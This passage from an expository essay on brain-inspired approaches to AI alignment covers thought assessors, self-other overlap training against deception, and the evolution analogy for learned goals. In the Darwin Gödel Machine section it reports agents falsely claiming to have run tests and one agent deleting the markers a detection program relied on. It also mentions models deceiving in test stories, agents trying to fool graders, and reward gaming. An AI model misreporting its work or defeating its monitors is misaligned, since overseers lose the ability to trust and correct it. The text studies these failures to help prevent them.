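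The assessor sends the hypothalamus only a forecast, such as "laughter is likely", and the innate circuit can act on that without any information about what a joke is. Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of assessors. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict crying, goosebumps or running away.

He wants researchers to find the innate circuits behind altruism and cooperation, edit them and install the edited versions in AI. He doesn't expect an intelligent machine to develop such motives otherwise. As evidence, he points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can make elaborate plans and answer questions about ethics correctly but don't feel moved to behave ethically.

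### What is evidence and what is conjecture

There is good evidence that the steering regions are elaborate. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues catalogued the cell types in the mouse brain and found a disproportionately large share of them in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Byrnes's model predicts this, because a general learning system can repeat the same circuit many times, while each instinct needs its own. But these regions also regulate breathing, body temperature and hormones, which could account for much of the variety.

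Other experiments link particular circuits to social behaviour. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead mice to seek company. Researchers have also found circuits for laughter in tickled rats.

Songbirds provide the closest match to the more unusual part of the model. A young bird memorises an adult's song, then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note is closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird's reward therefore depends on something it has learned, as Byrnes's model requires, and on the social setting. Fruit flies add a smaller piece of evidence. Their roughly 20 kinds of dopamine neuron send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can evidently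 train several assessors separately.

None of these experiments has shown that the human brain contains thought assessors for shame or kindness. Byrnes predicts that most assessors will be found in and around the striatum, but Marblestone says neither their biology nor their algorithms are fully worked out. He thinks testing the theory properly would take very large brain-mapping projects, and probably more than a few years.

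Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to true general intelligence. He expects engineers to arrive at a more brain-like design, with continual learning and innate rewards, and the model's relevance to AI depends on this further conjecture. Marblestone accepts that if language models turn out to be enough, we can learn little about AI safety from the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were language models, so AI can be dangerous without a brain-like design.

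Language models may also need thought assessors less than brains do. Genes cannot point to a learned concept, but a developer can describe kindness in English and have a second model grade the first one's behaviour. However, an agent may learn to fool the grader, as the Hugging Face attackers were trying to do. Choosing the right training signals matters for language models too, so that part of Byrnes's work could remain useful even if his forecast about AI is wrong. According to a summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he has now made reward function design a research priority alongside the study of human social instincts.

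### Working out what the brain rewards

Before anyone can copy the brain's reward function, they have to find out what it is. Mineault and colleagues describe several ways to try. Researchers could trace the wiring into dopamine neurons and study how genes shape an animal's preferences, starting with flies and mice because the tools for studying them are better. They could also calculate rewards from recordings of dopamine. Rearranging the formula for the temporal-difference error, δ, gives the reward:

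r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

Suppose dopamine neurons signal a prediction error of 0.3 as an animal moves from a situation worth 0.5 to one worth 0.6, and future rewards aren't discounted (γ = 1). The reward was then 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2. But a researcher has to estimate those two values. If the first situation was actually worth 0.3, the reward was zero, and the error came entirely from the improvement in the animal's prospects. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal and that their signals vary with the animal's internal state.

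Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. It rarely gives a single answer. Someone who refuses cake, for example, may dislike sweet things, be on a diet or have just eaten. The usual versions also assume the subject acts fairly rationally, and they work only in simple settings. Combining behaviour with brain recordings should rule out some explanations, but few researchers have tried it. Much of the research on human reward uses gambling games, which reveal little about why people enjoy company or feel guilty.

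Mineault and colleagues call the approach promising but challenging, and recommend starting with ancient drives that many species share. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay explored a similar idea in 2016, proposing that human values consist of a core shared with other mammals, plus human thinking and thousands of years of culture. For the core, they drew on the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who had identified seven basic emotional systems in mammals, including care, play, fear and rage. They hoped that knowledge of this core would help an AI learn what people value. Two years later, they and Adam Safron sensibly called for a systematic effort to replicate the most relevant findings before anyone built on them. Panksepp's list also shows why Byrnes wants to edit the drives before installing them, because it includes rage, which few people want a machine to be capable of.

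Even a perfect copy of the brain's reward function might not give an AI the brain's values. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that an agent needn't end up wanting the reward itself or what its designers intended. Many people, for example, believe heroin would feel wonderful but don't want to take it. Similarly, a household robot rewarded whenever it hears someone laugh might come to value good company, practical jokes or recordings of laughter, depending on what happens during training. Copying a child's innate rewards might therefore do little good unless the AI also has experiences like a child's. Reward functions still influence what an agent learns, but researchers have to test what it ends up pursuing, even if they copied the reward faithfully.

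### Training a model to treat others like itself

Some researchers have tried to produce concern for others in AI without working out how the brain's rewards produce it. When people watch someone in pain, their brains respond partly as if the pain were their own. This overlap is unusually strong in extraordinary altruists, such as people who donate a kidney to a stranger, and weaker in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested whether creating a similar overlap in language models would make them more honest.

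They gave each model pairs of prompts. In one, the model was planning to steal an item and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob was planning to steal the item and the model had to suggest a room to him. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity at one layer for each prompt and measured the difference:

D = average of (A_self − A_other)²

If three units have the values 2, 5 and 1 for the first prompt and 2, 3 and 0 for the second, the squared differences are 0, 4 and 1, and their mean, D, is about 1.7. Training adjusted the model to make D smaller, without using any information about which answer was right.

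In the main test's story, the model was in a house with Bob and knew which room held an expensive item and which held a cheap one. Its role was to steal the expensive item itself, and Bob asked where that item was. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the cheap item. They also tried two less similar stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The figures are percentages of deceptive answers.

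| Test | Mistral (7 billion weights) | Gemma (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar, before training | 73.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, with a request to be honest | 73.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Burglar, after training | 17.3 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| Treasure hunt, before training | 100 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Treasure hunt, after training | 99.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Escape room, before training | 98.8 | 98.8 | 100 |
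| Escape room, after training | 59.2 | 6.6 | 0.5 |

The training worked much better than asking for honesty, and in the two larger models the effect carried over to stories with different wording. The training barely affected Mistral in the treasure hunt. The two larger models lost about half a point out of ten on a test of general ability. All three could still usually tell what Bob believed when it differed from what they knew, though CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%. A workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* reported that the rate of deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9% for the same Mistral model, so the starting rate probably depends on details of the test.

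These are large effects, but they may have little to do with empathy. A model that wants to steal a vase and is advising itself will name the room with the vase. If training makes it process Bob's request in the same way, it will name that room to Bob too, and it could do so without any concern for Bob or the vase's owner. Carauleanu and colleagues compared this training only with the untrained model and the request for honesty. A better test would compare it with ordinary training on honest answers, using the same amount of data. The researchers had also told the models to want the item and keep others from stealing it, so the test doesn't show what the method would do to a model that deceives people for its own reasons.

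The measurements of overlap were mixed as well. The difference between self and other, averaged over one type of layer, shrank in Mistral and CalmeRys but not in Gemma. The researchers then looked at Gemma's attention layers and found a reduction there. The reduction may be real, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement they had chosen in advance.

In a second experiment, a blue agent knew which of two landmarks was the goal, and a red agent could find it only by following the blue one. The researchers first trained the blue agent with a reward for luring the red agent to the fake landmark. After training for overlap, the blue agent went more directly to the goal, although it still earned the reward for deception. Averaged over enough episodes, overlap also perfectly separated agents trained to be deceptive from those trained to be honest.

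But the team measured overlap by comparing the blue agent's internal activity when the red agent was out of sight with its activity when the red agent was nearby. An agent that ignored others would have perfect overlap. The honest agent had no reason to pay attention to the red one, while the deceptive agent had to watch it to trap it. The overlap that looks like empathy could therefore be indifference. Indifference is safer than deception, but an agent has to notice people to help them.

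Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were simple and want to try the method on models trained to hide their intentions over long periods. Full overlap would be undesirable. A doctor who feels exactly what a patient feels can't help much in an emergency, and a model that couldn't separate its own preferences from a user's might assume that the user wanted whatever it wanted.

### Sharing another agent's hunger

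In 2024, Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man gave simulated agents homeostatic rewards for keeping their energy near a target, then put them in situations where one could help another. In some versions, an agent could observe its partner's energy level, which the researchers called cognitive empathy. In others, the partner's level also affected the agent's own well-being, which they called affective empathy. Across three simple environments, the agents helped each other only when their well-being was linked.

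Suppose two agents each have a target energy level of 10. An agent's drive is its squared distance from the target, and its reward is the amount by which its drive falls. One agent is at 8, so its drive is 4, and its partner is at 4, with a drive of 36. The first agent has a meal that adds 2 to the energy of whichever agent eats it. If it eats the meal, its drive falls to 0 and it gets a reward of 4. If it gives the meal away, its partner's drive falls from 36 to 16, but the first agent gets no reward, even if it can see that its partner is hungry. If it also feels half of its partner's drive, giving the meal away brings a reward of half of 20, or 10, so it shares.

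The comparison isolates the effect of the shared state well, because observing the partner's hunger made no difference on its own. This also fits Zador's distinction between knowing and caring. But the reward nearly guarantees the result, because a competent agent will learn to improve its partner's condition if designers reward it for doing so. The experiment doesn't show that the agent would care about strangers, or about anything other than energy. The agent would also earn its reward by force-feeding a partner that wanted to fast.

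Designers have to choose how strongly to link each agent to others, and to which others. With the link at half strength, an agent whose own level has fallen to 0 would keep the meal, because eating it would earn 36 and giving it away only 10. A stronger link would make the agent more generous but could lead it to starve. The agents at OpenAI show that helping one's partners can be bad for everyone else.

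People sometimes escape the discomfort of sympathy without helping, for instance by crossing the road to avoid a beggar. Byrnes pointed out in 2025 that the reward that makes us compassionate can also lead us to dehumanise people, because seeing someone suffer hurts less if we think of them as an enemy. A machine might simply stop reading the sensor that reports its partner's state. Yoshida and Man tested their agents in worlds too simple to show whether they would do this.

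### Maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, suggested copying maternal instincts. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. Mothers evolved instincts that make a baby's cries hard to ignore. Hinton wanted AI to have something similar, so that it would keep caring about people after it became more intelligent than them. He admitted that he didn't know how to build it.

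Marblestone thinks that Byrnes's model could turn this "wacky-sounding idea" into a research programme, though still a speculative one. The work could start from some existing neuroscience. In 2014 Dulac's laboratory found a group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that control parenting. Male mice that have never mated usually attack pups, but activating these neurons made them groom the pups instead. Destroying the neurons in females stopped them from caring for pups. A small innate circuit can therefore strongly affect whether an animal cares for young. But these mice already had the other circuits needed for parenting, and nobody knows how to write an equivalent for a machine.

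Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing. She wanted AI that preserves people's dignity and their ability to make their own decisions. This is a serious objection, because a good mother overrules her baby all the time, for example about what it eats and when it sleeps. An AI with the same attitude to adults might protect them well but leave them little freedom. Hinton could reply that mothers gradually let their children go, but they do so because the children grow up, and people may never catch up with the AI.

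Yann LeCun was more sympathetic. He called Hinton's proposal a simplified version of his own, which is to build AI that can act only to achieve the objectives people give it, within fixed limits. He compared those built-in objectives and limits to animal instincts. His version avoids some of the problems with copying the maternal instinct, but engineers would still have to write the objectives, which copying an instinct was supposed to avoid.

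Maternal care is also less reliable than Hinton implies. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented that mammal mothers, including human ones, may abandon or even kill their young when food is short or they have no help. An AI that copied maternal care faithfully might stop caring for people when supporting them took too many resources. Designers could try to leave out this tendency, but they would first have to find out whether it is separate from the rest of maternal care.

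Parental instincts can also respond to the wrong target. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick several times its own size, because the chick's gaping mouth and rapid calls trigger the same response as a nest full of young warblers. An AI whose care depended on a few simple signals could be just as easy to exploit, including by another AI that imitated those signals.

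## Did evolution give brains the goals it selected for?

A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is helping to spread another species' genes instead of its own. Some AI researchers treat cases like this as a warning. Training, like natural selection, keeps whatever scores well, so a trained system may end up pursuing something other than what its makers scored. If evolution failed to make brains pursue what it selected for, even over hundreds of millions of years, its methods are a poor model for aligning AI. Other researchers think that evolution did rather well, or that engineers can learn almost nothing from its record.

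### Sweetness without sugar, sex without children

A taste for sweetness helped early foragers because they could tell from one bite whether a plant was worth gathering. Sucralose sets off the same taste receptors but supplies almost no energy, and people like it anyway. Similarly, people enjoy sex even when contraception prevents pregnancy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, observed in an essay on Read the Sequences, a collection of his work, that our brains don't check whether sex can produce a child before making it pleasurable.

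Contraception is a stronger example than diet cola because it directly reduces the number of descendants a person leaves, and the people who use it know that. Someone who drinks diet cola may already get too many calories, so avoiding more could well be good for their evolutionary fitness. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would donate sperm as often as clinics let them, but few do.

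Evan Hubinger and four colleagues turned the example into a general argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches through possible settings of a network for one that scores well. They warned that the search might find a system that itself pursues a goal, and that this goal could differ from the developers' as long as pursuing it earned good scores during training. Their precedent was evolution, which selected for fitness and produced people who plan for other things. They explained that fitness was a difficult goal to instil because early humans couldn't perceive DNA or work out how their actions affected the spread of their genes. A brain that pursued fitness would have needed innate knowledge of genetics, whereas food and pain are much easier to detect.

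Yudkowsky used the precedent in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, and he and Nate Soares made it central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI trained to be helpful to acquire preferences that only coincided with helpfulness during training. Once it had enough power to satisfy those preferences in other ways, it would no longer need to help people, just as a dieter who has sucralose, one of the book's examples, doesn't need sugar.

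*The Road to Wanting*, on the book's companion site, If Anyone Builds It, explains why selection should produce goals. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, leave it at the entrance and check inside for problems. Each time he moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked again, forty times in all. In another colony of the same species, a wasp skipped the check after two or three repetitions. An animal that pursues an outcome can get round obstacles that defeat a fixed routine, so selection tends to favour it. But selection can only favour what worked in the past, and feedback that kept an organism alive in one environment can kill it in another.

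### Genes, brains and a great many deaths

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who evolved neural networks on computers in the early 1990s, agrees that brains don't pursue fitness as such. He nevertheless thinks that evolution solved an alignment problem. In his analogy, genes are to the brains they build as people would be to a more capable AI. Genes change slowly and perceive nothing, while a brain can react to a predator within a fraction of a second. If the brain pursues the wrong things, the animal dies without offspring and its genes disappear with it. (Genes don't literally want anything. Biologists talk as if they did because it helps to predict which traits will spread.)

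Miller illustrates the problem with the animals that were first evolving complex brains, about 540 million years ago. A brain that learns needs rewards, but nothing in the sea is labelled good or bad, so the animal's inherited wiring has to do the labelling. If that wiring is wrong, the ability to learn makes the harm worse. If a mutation made swimming towards large animals with sharp teeth rewarding, the animal would get better at it until it was eaten. If a mutation made the features of fertile mates unpleasant, the animal would learn to avoid them and leave no young.

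The animals that survived had many specific drives, such as hunger, fear and sexual attraction, instead of a single drive for fitness. Miller compares this to the human skeleton, which has 206 bones instead of one all-purpose bone. The drives often conflict, as when a gazelle wants to eat fresh grass but also sees a lion, and the animal acts on whichever drive is stronger at that moment.

Miller thinks a general goal would work badly because an animal gets too little information about its fitness and gets it too late. He doesn't think animals lack the brainpower for such a goal. For example, an animal that mates with a sibling may have sickly descendants, but it would have to wait months or years to find out, and many invertebrates die before they see any of their young. No animal could learn from that feedback. Selection can still remove the animals that find their siblings attractive, so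 an aversion to incest can evolve without any animal knowing the reason for it. Miller adds that a general goal would be easier for mutations to damage, for other animals to exploit and for the animal itself to cheat.

Even specific drives need constant correction, because other animals evolve ways to get around them. Mosquitoes have evolved saliva that numbs the skin, which makes their bites harder to notice. Some male insects give females what look like gifts of food but contain none. The victims then evolve better defences, and the exploiters evolve ways around those.

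Miller cautions that although most animals alive today pursue things that serve their genes, they descend from the rare successes. Countless others learned the wrong things and died, and most vertebrate species go extinct within about a million years. Failures on that scale would be unacceptable with a powerful AI. He also doubts that any single reward function will suit every AI system. A household robot that looks after children, for example, probably needs different protections from a system that shares electricity and computing power with people.

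Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems somewhat as Miller does, replies to the argument from failure that evolution solves every problem by enormous amounts of trial and error, even problems a human engineer would find simple. The number of deaths therefore doesn't show whether good rewards are hard to design. This seems right, but engineers can avoid most of that trial and error only if they can measure their progress, as the Wright brothers did with lift, and nobody has an equally good measure of whether an AI's goals are safe.

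### Creatures that inherit their goals

David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a small version of this problem in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Their creatures moved around a grid containing food, predators, walls and trees to hide in. Each creature had two neural networks. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (1993) that an evaluation network scored how good the creature's situation was, and an action network chose where to move. Creatures inherited both networks, with occasional mutations, but only the action network changed during their lives.

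A creature learned by comparing the scores of successive situations:

reward = E(now) − E(before)

where E is the output of the evaluation network. Suppose a creature scores its situation at 0.4, steps towards a plant, and scores the new situation at 0.7. The reward is 0.3, so the action network becomes more likely to make that move again. If a creature inherits a network that gives high scores to being near predators, the same rule teaches it to approach them. The programmers never told the creatures what was good. Those that ate enough and avoided being eaten had offspring, and their evaluation networks spread.

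Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Populations that only learned came close behind, and those that only evolved did much worse. But they published few of their settings and no statistical tests. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the world and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, stopping a run at 2,000 steps if any creatures were still alive. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out.

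| Population | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The top results are in the same order as in the original, but inheritance helped surprisingly little. The goals and habits that the learning creatures inherited added about 60 steps in total, while replacing both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules added about 200. Without learning, evolution did worse than random movement. Two thousand steps may have been too few for selection to achieve much, so the simulation is better as a demonstration of how goals can evolve than as evidence that evolution reliably finds good ones.

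Ackley and Littman also let one successful population run far longer. Early on, as Mitchell and Forrest describe, the genes for valuing food were nearly uniform, because the creatures still had to learn to approach it. Later, most creatures approached food from birth, and the genes for valuing it began to vary. In a related effect, which Ackley and Littman called shielding, good innate habits make a creature behave well despite a bad evaluation network, so selection does not remove the network.

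That result is more worrying for AI than the survival times. A creature can carry a bad goal for generations without anyone being able to tell from its behaviour, and if its surroundings change so that the old habit no longer works, it will start learning from that goal. The long-running population eventually died out, though we can't tell from a single run whether its goals were the cause.

### Training a brain and training a model

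The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution is the wrong comparison altogether. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to the fear that AI will suddenly become much more capable and its makers' safety methods will fail to keep up, as natural selection failed to keep up with human technology. His reply also applies to goals.

Evolution selects genomes. A genome specifies a brain's learning method and its rewards, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. Pope conservatively estimates that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one small adjustment in that time, and it never corrects an animal that starts to learn something that will harm its fitness. AI developers, by contrast, change a model's weights directly, choose what it learns from and reward or penalise particular answers.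 In Pope's view, a developer would have to do something very foolish to reproduce evolution's failure, such as giving a system rewards that weren't based on what people wanted and then letting it learn unsupervised.

He also denies that contraception shows a trained system going wrong in a new environment. Each brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, he argues, so ancient and modern people are more like two separately trained models than one model before and after release.

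This is a good objection to using contraception to forecast how language models will behave, but evolution is still relevant. Modern people have much the same innate rewards as their distant ancestors. Evolution did shape those rewards, yet some people now learn from them to prefer sucralose. A learner can therefore learn the wrong thing from a reward function that worked in a different environment. If future AI has built-in rewards and keeps learning after release, as Byrnes expects, its developers will be in much the same position as evolution, unless they keep monitoring and correcting it.

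In 2021 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported direct evidence of the failure that Pope says contraception doesn't illustrate. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the far right. They had trained the agent directly, and its weights didn't change when the coin moved. The agent was simple and the mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but developers can't easily check for a coincidence they don't know is in their data.

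### Learning from childhood instead

Pope had already offered a replacement for the evolution analogy. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) was part of a series on shard theory, an account of human values that he developed with Alex Turner. According to the theory, reward strengthens certain thoughts, which gradually form "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. For example, a child who has enjoyed playing with dogs comes to care about them, and as an adult wouldn't want a future without dogs.

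On this view, researchers should ask how a person's rewards and experiences produce that person's values. One of Pope's reasons is that training a model resembles a brain's learning more than it resembles the selection of genomes, because training and learning both change the thinking system itself. Another is that humans evolved only once, but billions of people have grown up with different rewards and surroundings, and researchers can still study people who are growing up now. He also argues that evolution never had a chance to make people value genetic fitness. No prehistoric human had the concept, so none could have valued it, and selection can't favour a trait that nobody has.

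He gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking about AI's goals, and human evolution about 4%. The rest went to other evidence, including experiments on AI, and he later said the experiments deserved much more weight. He doesn't claim that people are aligned with their own rewards. Most would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. This is reassuring evidence that learned values can be stable, but it is less reassuring for a developer who hopes a model will value exactly what its reward function scores.

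Miller objects that shard theory treats the mind as close to a blank slate, with a few crude rewards shaping everything else. If that were true, he says, one cleverly designed reward function might be enough for AI. He thinks evolution instead supplied many specialised motives, and he has pointed to research suggesting that people's values are partly heritable. Byrnes, whose work influenced shard theory, replied that he considers the brain's rewards quite complicated. He guesses that a reasonably complete description of the human hypothalamus would take a few thousand lines of simplified code. He also thinks people can reliably learn similar values because they have similar rewards and upbringings. Values could still be heritable on this view, since genes could influence them by changing what a person finds rewarding.

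The dispute is therefore mostly about how many innate rewards there are. It doesn't undermine the comparison with childhood, though it makes the comparison less reassuring. Children usually grow up caring about other people, but they start with rewards that evolution shaped for life in groups, while an AI has only the rewards its developers give it.

### Two meanings of success

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on what counts as success. If evolution had to produce animals that want to maximise their fitness, it failed with every species, because no animal brain seems to have that as its overriding goal. A weaker standard, that animals' behaviour usually serves their fitness, is rather easy to meet, since every surviving species meets it.

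*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* uses the second standard and counts copies of genes. There are now more than 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so human intelligence has been very good for human genes. The essay adds that if clever species often stopped reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of their cities. This is weak evidence, since only one species is known to have built cities. The current population also doesn't show whether the success will last. In more than half of countries, women now have too few children to keep the population steady without immigration, and contraception has been widely available for only a few generations.

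*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that selection favoured particular traits, such as enjoying food and sex, and that fitness only measures how strongly it favoured them. People still enjoy both, so if the analogy with evolution holds, AI should mostly keep doing what its training rewarded. This is a fair correction to the idea that human motives broke down when contraception arrived, but it would not reassure a developer whose training had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. People kept their drive for sex, but contraception let them satisfy it without having children.

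Humans used contraception to separate sex from reproduction. An animal that can do little to change its environment may have drives that stay useful for a very long time. A more capable animal can change its environment to suit its drives, and a very capable AI could do the same. Evolution may still adapt to contraception, because people who want children for their own sake will tend to have more of them, and any genes that encourage this desire will become more common over many generations. AI developers can correct a system much faster, provided they notice the problem and the system doesn't prevent them from retraining it.

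## What happens when evolution itself is the design method?

Natural selection produced eyes, wings and brains without a designer, though it did not give animals the goal of fitness. Since the 1960s engineers have tried to get similar results from evolutionary algorithms. In 2006 NASA launched small satellites carrying an antenna that was designed this way and looks like a badly bent paperclip.

### Packing a rucksack by natural selection

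Suppose a hiker can carry 10 kg and wants the most useful load.

| Item | Weight (kg) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Tent | 5 | 9 |
| Food | 4 | 7 |
| Stove | 3 | 5 |
| Rope | 2 | 3 |
| Lamp | 1 | 2 |

The program writes each load as five digits, one per item in that order, with 1 for "take it" and 0 for "leave it". A load's score is the total usefulness of its items, or zero if it weighs more than 10 kg. The program starts with random loads, say 10010 (tent and rope, 12 points), 01001 (food and lamp, 9), 00110 (stove and rope, 8) and 11100 (tent, food and stove, zero because it is too heavy). It discards the two worst and breeds from the others.

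A mutation flips a digit at random. It might turn 10010 into 10011, which adds the lamp and scores 14. A crossover joins part of one parent to part of the other. The first digit of 10010 followed by the last four of 01001 gives 11001, or tent, food and lamp. This load weighs exactly 10 kg and scores 18, the best possible score. Real searches usually take many more generations. A computer could try all 32 loads here, but fifty items would allow more than a quadrillion.

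Searches like this can get stuck. Tent, stove and rope weigh 10 kg and score 17. Dropping any of them lowers the score, and adding anything makes the load too heavy. A program that keeps only its best load and changes one item at a time therefore can't get from this load to one that scores 18.

Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best solution of each kind, even if other kinds score higher. Suppose the program keeps the best load for each number of items. It drops the rope and keeps the tent and stove (14) as its best pair, then drops the stove and keeps the tent (9) as its best single item. Adding food to the tent gives a better pair (16), and adding the lamp to that gives 18. The first two steps lowered the score, but the program kept the results because each was the best load of its size so far. This type of search produced the damaged walking robot's map of gaits.

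### Language models as a source of mutations

Random changes work well enough on strings of digits, but a random change to a computer program usually breaks it. Researchers therefore began using language models to propose the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this idea to a system called Evolution through Large Models, which used a model trained on code to generate mutations. This differs greatly from biology, where mutations happen without regard to whether they will help. Because the model is trained on a great deal of human code, it can suggest changes that a programmer might try.

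AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs, has language models modify some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), its methods for keeping the population varied include quality-diversity search and "islands", separate populations that evolve mostly on their own.

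AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, including when the entries are complex numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and programmers can apply it repeatedly to larger matrices. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by working through the algebra, but it is harder for outsiders to check Google's claim that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists circuit design among the system's other uses.

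Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But people still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### How much of the progress is evolution?

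An evolutionary program might find a new algorithm or just adjust the numbers in an old one. To find out which, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. Each run made 100 attempts at a mathematical or programming problem.

The systems most often adjusted numbers, but changes to a program's efficiency or overall design were more likely to raise its score. About 30% of the lines they added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. The best program in a run typically had only four to six steps of ancestry, and most attempts led nowhere. This looks more like repeated, skilled guessing than the slow accumulation of small improvements in living things.

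Pelleriti and colleagues also cite work by Gideoni and others showing that simple methods can match elaborate evolutionary ones. This comparison matters most for biomimicry because the language model and the scoring program may account for most of the success. However, the study didn't include AlphaEvolve, and a population could matter more in much longer runs.

### An agent that rewrites itself

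In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are nearly always impossible to obtain, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model that never changes and two simple tools for running commands and editing files. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive, preferring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the records of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

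After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of problems on a test called SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20% for the first agent. It had gained more precise editing tools and the ability to make several attempts and choose the best. OpenAI, which had helped create the test, withdrew its support in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks rejected correct answers. The improvement is still meaningful because both agents used the same language model. It also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

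The results on a second test, Polyglot, show how selection can inflate a score. On the 50 problems used to choose between agents, the score rose from 14% to 38%. On the full set, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain nearly a third smaller.

The team also ran two ablations. When the original agent made all the modifications, progress soon tapered off. When the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, one bad change held back everything after it. Letting improved agents make the modifications and keeping an archive both seem to help, and the best agent's ancestry included two drops in score. But always building on the latest version is a weak alternative to the archive, and would be easier to beat than a search that builds on the best version so far.

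*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't alter the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive. Hyperagents, from 2026, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

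### Getting what you select for

In 2018, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of other researchers published *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of stories about evolutionary algorithms that had surprised them. Karl Sims, for example, evolved simulated creatures by selecting the fastest, hoping they would learn to walk or crawl. Some instead grew into tall, rigid towers that fell over, which gave them a high speed for as long as the test lasted. Other researchers evolved repairs to a faulty sorting program. Their test checked only whether the output was in order, so one program passed by always returning an empty list.

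The Darwin Gödel Machine did something similar in a side experiment. Its agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they hadn't run, and the researchers tried to evolve this habit away by scoring agents with a program that looked for certain markers in the agents' records. Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that took part in the project, reported that one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the program could no longer detect the false claims. The researchers caught this because they had recorded every change. In the paper's main discussion of safety, Zhang and colleagues report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, but they warn that repeated self-modification could amplify whatever a benchmark fails to measure.

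Preventing agents from altering the scoring program or the records it reads would stop tampering. It wouldn't have stopped the falling towers, which were a specification failure, like the cleaning robot that covers its camera. The towers got a high score, without breaking any rule, for something nobody wanted.

Testing on fresh problems catches some of these failures, but only those that the score measures. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs on hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, improving their public scores but not their hidden ones. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden test while its public score rose.

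### When the copies compete

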